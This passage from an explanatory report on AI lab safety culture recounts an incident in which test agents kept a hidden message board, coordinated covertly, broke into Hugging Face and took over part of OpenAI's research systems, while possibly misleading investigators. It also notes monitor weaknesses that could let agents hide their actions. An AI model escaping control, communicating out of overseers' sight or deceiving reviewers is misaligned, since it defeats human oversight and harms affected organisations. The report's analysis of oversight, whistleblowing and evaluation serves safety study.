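| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its role |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, within a week of the restart.

The leaders in charge on 5 July did not know that the message board existed, although a team had seen it in May and responders had traced activity to it on 27 June. The leaders treated the problem as a software flaw, fixed it and restarted the tests. Rebuilding the service happened to wipe the message board, but the agents had a new one by 8 July. Neither account explains whom, if anyone, the team had told in May, and neither suggests that anyone kept quiet out of fear.

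An invented calculation shows what the leaders lost. Suppose one odd event in 100 comes from models that are seriously trying to get out, and each of the three sightings before the restart is five times as likely if they are. The odds start at 1 to 99. Somebody who knows of one sighting would put the odds at 5 to 99, or about 5%, and might reasonably let the tests continue. Somebody who knows of all three would put them at 125 to 99, or 56%. The company can therefore miss the danger even if nobody is careless. The calculation exaggerates a little because it treats the sightings as independent.

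Hindsight makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. The tests asked models to hack, so a little hacking may have looked normal on 27 June, and outsiders don't know how many similar alerts came to nothing. OpenAI itself wavered over how much to concede. It wrote in its technical account, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary published the same day it wrote "should have".

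A different warning did reach executives, when two employees emailed them about poor monitoring, but the release date took priority. OpenAI has since acknowledged that the software it uses to read models' written reasoning was not running on these tests. It estimates that the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems.

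### Deciding in advance who can stop a run

OpenAI is writing rules to address the gap between noticing a problem and deciding what to do about it. The rules will specify which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. They are also meant to bring together security and model-behaviour specialists, who had each had only part of the information.

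Software now calls responders at any hour for the most severe alerts. Under the 30-minute rule for clearing an alert, staff need a reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June they let one continue because they saw no need to stop it. The company is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers, which would remove one point where a warning can stall. OpenAI had already announced these changes when it took a long time to halt September's run, so the written rule had not yet become a habit.

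Most of the plan concerns alerts that software raises. OpenAI says the new protocol will also cover misbehaviour that employees spot, but it sets no deadline for answering an employee who emails an executive. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a staff member who disagrees with a safety decision can file a formal differing opinion. A panel reviews it, with a member chosen from a list the objector proposes. A senior manager must then reply in writing, even if the Commission rejects the objection, and the objector can appeal.

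### Six days on site

Three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI first offered two days, then invited them back twice when they found the data incomplete. They received roughly 1,300 records of agents' work and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), described how about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

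OpenAI limited the reviewers to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the episodes in May and the agents' later takeover of part of OpenAI's own research systems. The review also didn't cover OpenAI's investigation process or its planned remedies. It is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it can't show why the May warning had no effect.

Wijk and colleagues disclosed other limits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their text, though they state that, apart from the places they mark, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They could not run the model responsible for most of the attack. Because the records were so long, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They stood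 by their findings but admitted that they had chosen some of their wording partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

Before the review, METR had called for much more. According to The Decoder, it wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved and search its training data for earlier incidents, and it expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

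Some readers on LessWrong thought the review was barely independent. In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one critic praised the investigators but argued that OpenAI could refuse them access next time if it disliked their conclusions. The critic wanted a law requiring companies to admit investigators with the editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. Others thought the review was far better than having only the company's version. OpenAI had no obligation to publish this much detail, as Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out, so there might have been no outside review at all under stricter terms.

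### From exit agreements to whistleblower law

Until 2024, criticising OpenAI could be risky even after leaving the company. In May of that year the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing staff had to promise never to disparage OpenAI or reveal that they had made the promise. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and thought it would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat, and the company withdrew it.

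The following month, 13 current and former employees of AI labs, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced AI". They asked companies to abandon such promises, to set up anonymous channels for reporting risks to boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. In July, whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from reporting to the authorities. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to do so.

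California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, turned part of this into law. Developers of the most powerful models may not use a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. The EU's code of practice, which companies sign to show they comply with the AI Act, includes a promise not to retaliate. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains both for lab staff.

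| | SB 53 and related California law | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents; for breaches of the law, any employee in California | Anyone with information from work for a company that signed |
| What they can report | A catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law, which includes a large developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework | Systemic risks from the company's models |
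| To whom | Government authorities, managers, and colleagues with the power to investigate | The competent authorities |
| Main gaps | Contractors, outside evaluators, smaller dangers, talking to the press | Companies that did not sign, talking to the press |

SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, and that involves one of a few listed causes, such as a model escaping control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not count, while New York protects people who report a danger to even one person. An engineer who saw agents on the internet in late May could hardly have shown that more than 50 lives were at stake. It would have been safer to report that OpenAI was breaching its own safety framework, if the engineer knew the framework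 well enough to say so.

It is also unclear which employees count as responsible for critical incidents. LawAI thinks the phrase could cover anyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide. An earlier draft of the bill protected contractors, who often test models for dangerous behaviour, but a California Assembly committee analysis lists their removal among the changes. Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* credits the law with requiring a secure channel for concerns but warns that its narrow coverage may have "a further chilling effect" on employees.

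The secure channel may be more useful than the protection from punishment. Large developers must let the responsible employees report anonymously, update them every month on what the company is doing about the report, and brief the board every quarter. In July 2026, this would have let employees raise a concern about untested safeguards without going through the executives who had set the release date, although a quarterly briefing is slow when tests restart within two days.

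Anonymity doesn't fully remove the danger of retaliation. Employees need only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but SB 53 protects them only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the danger or breach is real. If someone reports an honest hunch and their name leaks, they could have no claim under the law. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's other rules. For a company with billions in revenue, the chance that the employee sues for damages is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

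The EU code allows more people to speak up and defines retaliation more broadly, to include bad performance reviews and a hostile workplace as well as dismissal. Since August 2026, employees whose contracts fall under EU law have also had enforceable rights under the EU's whistleblowing directive. Most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's engineers work in California, so their protection under the code depends largely on the European Commission holding the companies to it.

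Neither text clearly protects an engineer who takes a concern to METR, because METR is not a public authority. A company can fill that gap itself. Hindustan Times reports that when Anthropic agreed this autumn to give METR's staff access similar to its own employees', it told employees they should share information with METR, except on listed subjects such as the design of its models. An engineer there who sees agents leaving each other messages can tell a METR evaluator without first having to judge whether the problem could kill 50 people.

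## Measuring whether staff accept the rules

Most engineers never report a problem, so a lab can't learn how they treat the rules from even a good reporting channel. It could ask them in a safety climate survey, which industrial companies have used since Zohar's 1980 study of Israeli factories. Psychologists have compared the answers to these surveys with how people behave and how often they get hurt.

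### What a climate survey asks

Staff rate a list of statements anonymously, usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The questionnaire that Zohar and Luria published in 2005 covers top management and the direct supervisor separately. Workers rate, for example, whether management considers safety when it sets production schedules, and whether their supervisor refuses to ignore safety rules when work falls behind. An AI lab would have to write its own versions, such as:

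- My team leader would let a release slip rather than start a job without an approved safety case.
- Senior researchers wait for safety reviews like everybody else.
- If I stopped a run over a false alarm, nobody would hold it against me.

These statements measure climate, not an engineer's own opinion of the rules. To find out whether people accept a rule, the lab needs statements such as "If the company dropped this rule tomorrow, I would keep following it."

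Before researchers treat a team's average score as its climate, they check that its members agree. A common index, which Lawrence James and colleagues proposed in 1984, is 1 − s²/2 for a five-point scale, where s² is the variance of the team's answers and 2 is the variance that random answers would produce. If five engineers answer 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5, the average is 4 and the index is 0.75, just above the usual threshold of 0.7. If another five answer 1, 4, 5, 5 and 5, the average is also 4, but the variance is 3 and the index falls below zero. That team has no shared climate, and the lab would learn more from the person who answered 1 than from the average. But in a team of five, the lab can hardly look for that person without breaking its promise of anonymity.

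### What the answers predict

Christian and colleagues pooled 90 studies in 2009. Safety knowledge and safety motivation each correlated with safe behaviour at about 0.6, and safety climate did at about 0.5. A group's shared climate correlated with accidents and injuries at about −0.39, while one person's own view of the climate did at only about −0.14.

If half of a company's teams have a bad accident record, a correlation of −0.39 is roughly equivalent to 30% of the teams with a better climate having a bad record, compared with 70% of the teams with a worse one. At −0.14, the figures would be 43% and 57%. A survey can therefore help a lab decide which teams to visit first, but it can't show that any one team is safe. The correlations with behaviour may also be too high, because in many studies the same people rated both the climate and their own conduct.

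In 2010 Jeremy Beus, Stephanie Payne and colleagues compared studies that measured safety climate before injuries with studies that measured it afterwards. Injuries predicted an organisation's climate better than climate predicted injuries. Each probably affects the other. People who see a colleague get hurt conclude that management doesn't take safety seriously, and people who believe that take less care. A survey at OpenAI in August 2026 would have picked up staff's reaction to the Hugging Face break-in in July, so a low score would not have shown that a poor climate caused the break-in. To investigate that, the lab would need a survey from the spring.

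Beus and colleagues also found that climate predicted injuries less well when researchers counted injuries over a longer period, so a lab would have to repeat its survey. Workers' perception of management's commitment to safety was the most reliable predictor of injuries.

Factories have enough cuts and falls to test whether a questionnaire's scores track injuries. Even if the true correlation between scores and incidents were −0.39, an AI lab would need about 50 teams for a good chance of detecting it, and each team would need enough incidents to tell a good record from a bad one. Labs have too few serious incidents for that, so they would be using a questionnaire that psychologists tested on other dangers.

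### Asking people whether they broke a rule

Engineers may not trust an anonymous survey from an employer that logs what they do on its computers. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed a way around such distrust in 1965. In a simple later version, the survey asks engineers whether they skipped a review this year, and each tosses a coin in private before answering. Those who get heads say "yes" whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly, so a "yes" doesn't prove that an engineer skipped a review. If 60% say yes, about 50 points come from those who got heads. The other 10 points come from the half who got tails, so about 20% of the staff skipped a review.

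The coin makes the estimate less precise. With 200 engineers, the 20% could be as low as 6% or as high as 34%. Some people also say "no" after getting heads, because even a meaningless confession feels uncomfortable, and this makes the estimate too low. Still, Gerty Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues pooled studies of such methods in 2005 and found that people admitted to more than under direct questioning.

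### Signs that are hard to stage

A lab can also look at its own records for evidence that staff would find difficult to fake:

- **Conduct near a deadline.** If 2% of jobs start without approval in an ordinary week and 10% do in the week before a release, staff treat the rule as optional when it costs them most.
- **The number and source of near-miss reports.** People who accept the rules report their own mistakes, and they do so in product teams as well as the safety team. If software raises 98 of every 100 alerts, people may be keeping quiet about what they see.
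- **Exceptions.** A lab should worry if the same few famous researchers ask for most of them, or if the manager who grants them shares the researchers' deadline. A year without any requests is also suspicious, because engineers may have found a way round the rule.
- **Halts that cost something.** OpenAI's August pause and Anthropic's November one were expensive, but executives ordered them. An engineer who stopped a run just before a release, turned out to be wrong and still got promoted the next year would be better evidence about daily work.

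All of these measures can mislead. A rise in exceptions may mean that a rule is badly written, and a team may have few near misses because its work is harmless. The measures also stop working once managers tie rewards to them. BP's injury rate became a poor warning when bonuses depended on it, and a lab that sets each team a quota of near-miss reports is likely to receive that number however many near misses occur.

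### What outsiders can read

Outsiders have none of these records, so most of them start with what companies publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies, which are the documents explaining how each company will find and control catastrophic risks. The researchers, most of them at SaferAI, took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each company a percentage on every criterion, with the passage that supported it and suggestions for improvement.

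Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would have scored 54%. Risk culture was one of six headings under governance, alongside subjects such as audit and board oversight. The median for governance as a whole was 20%, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

These scores are based on documents. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not reflect practice, and that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A lab may have excellent habits that it never wrote down, or publish a good paragraph about openness without practicing it. The law may widen this gap, because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to delete any promise about culture that it might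 not keep. Anthropic has also replaced the policy that its 34% was based on.

Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, using public material and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. On governance and accountability, the domain closest to safety culture, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, and no other company more than a C−.

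The wider evidence sometimes showed that companies' conduct didn't match their policies. The experts thought that Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper but that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They also objected that OpenAI's leaders could overrule its Safety Advisory Group.

The Index could still miss a great deal. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company ran a broad set of tests and worked with many outside testers. By the time the Index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, one OpenAI team had already seen agents reaching the internet against the rules. The experts can't be blamed for missing this sign, since even OpenAI's leaders hadn't grasped its importance.

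### Evaluators inside the building

Outsiders who work inside a lab, known as embedded evaluators, can see more than documents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier, and that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and norms as on the model. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour and wants to do embedded evaluations, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

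An evaluator who sits with a team could see whether reviewers read safety cases or just approve them, and what the team does when an alert interrupts a release. The researchers who sat in English intensive-care units found this way that few doctors used the checklist as intended. But people behave better when they are being observed. In a Toronto hospital where dispensers recorded every use, Jocelyn Srigley and colleagues (2014) found that staff cleaned their hands two to three times as often when an auditor was in sight. Staff may get more used to an evaluator who stays for months than to an auditor on a short visit, which is a reason to prefer long stays.

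Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its models in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, their access is broadly comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic may remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators get less; SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, needs the company's permission to publish.

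OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with two of those at OpenAI.

| Evaluator | Length of stay | Which staff they can talk to | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing | Anthropic encourages all staff to share information with them | Their own findings, without prior approval |
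| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | People OpenAI has approved; for others, they must involve OpenAI first | Two reports, from which OpenAI may cut confidential information but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Results on released models only; a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board sees everything |

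METR will also study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

In September, Altman promised to match Anthropic's "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's own access is not comparable to that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily admitted credible organisations, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise".

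The programme's limits matter most for finding out how staff treat the rules. The researcher Sydney Von Arx points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that nobody in the programme can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, although it can reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm it. This rule keeps gossip out of reports, but if an engineer admits that the whole team skips reviews, it also gives OpenAI a say in whether the public finds out. The four assessments concentrate on models and monitoring software, so they could all go well without anyone learning whether engineers wait for approval.

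OpenAI replies that the industry has no standards for this work yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The company has reason to be careful. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that AI companies worry evaluators could take secrets to rivals. In the pilot review it describes, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research worked under escort for three weeks on devices that never left the premises. They found weaknesses that could have let agents hide what they were doing. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live safeguards, though the researchers had not verified the fixes. Supervised access can evidently produce useful findings, at least about software.

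Evaluators' independence is harder to protect. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves members of the assessment teams and sets different terms for each organisation. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, which the article discloses. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will list the access it requested but didn't get. Under Anthropic's rules, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. Even with such rules, evaluators depend on the company to invite them back.

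Amodei's model is the supervisors who work inside large banks, and their record is mixed. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision, and his 2009 report found that its staff were too deferential to the banks. Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner placed at Goldman Sachs, later claimed that the New York Fed dismissed her for refusing to soften a finding. The New York Fed denied this, and a court threw out her case. Those examiners worked for a public authority with legal powers, which METR doesn't have.

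More outsiders will be examining safety at AI developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case goes far enough, the state's lawyers could demand the Slack messages that the assessors can't read.

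### Whether culture is the right thing to measure

Measuring whether staff accept the rules would matter less if safety depended mainly on how a lab designs its systems. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that safety is a property of the whole system of people, machines, incentives and management. (AUC is a common score for how well a model performs.) Accidents can happen even when every part works as intended, and the people involved usually act in good faith. Kroll and colleagues criticise companies that treat audits and paperwork as rituals without asking how they reduce risk. They think the best protection is a design in which the dangerous situation can't arise.

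On that view, a good culture allows safe acts but doesn't guarantee them, because engineers who feel free to stop a run may still not stop it. In OpenAI's September incident, a reviewer had acknowledged the alert, but the run went on for hours.

A rough calculation strengthens the objection. Suppose 300 engineers each face ten chances a week to take a shortcut. If they resist 99% of the time, the lab has 30 breaches a week. Even if they resist 99.9% of the time, it has three a week, or more than 150 a year. An intruder may need only one breach, and software that blocks the shortcut would prevent them all.

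However, software blocks only the shortcuts that somebody thought of, and people decide whether to switch it on. In July, for example, OpenAI's monitoring software was idle. Kroll and colleagues also see a role for culture. They recommend senior safety posts, honest self-criticism after near misses, and rewards for "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for what could go wrong. Their evidence comes mainly from disasters such as Challenger, which can show that organisations ignored known hazards but not how often a good culture prevented an accident.

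They also argue that AI is less novel than its developers think and that ordinary safety engineering applies to it. That is persuasive for access controls and release schedules. But unlike a rubber seal, an AI model may try to get around its controls, so a lab has to keep checking them. OpenAI's agents had a new message board within three days of staff wiping the old one. A rule can make engineers run these checks, but it can't make them curious about what the checks missed.
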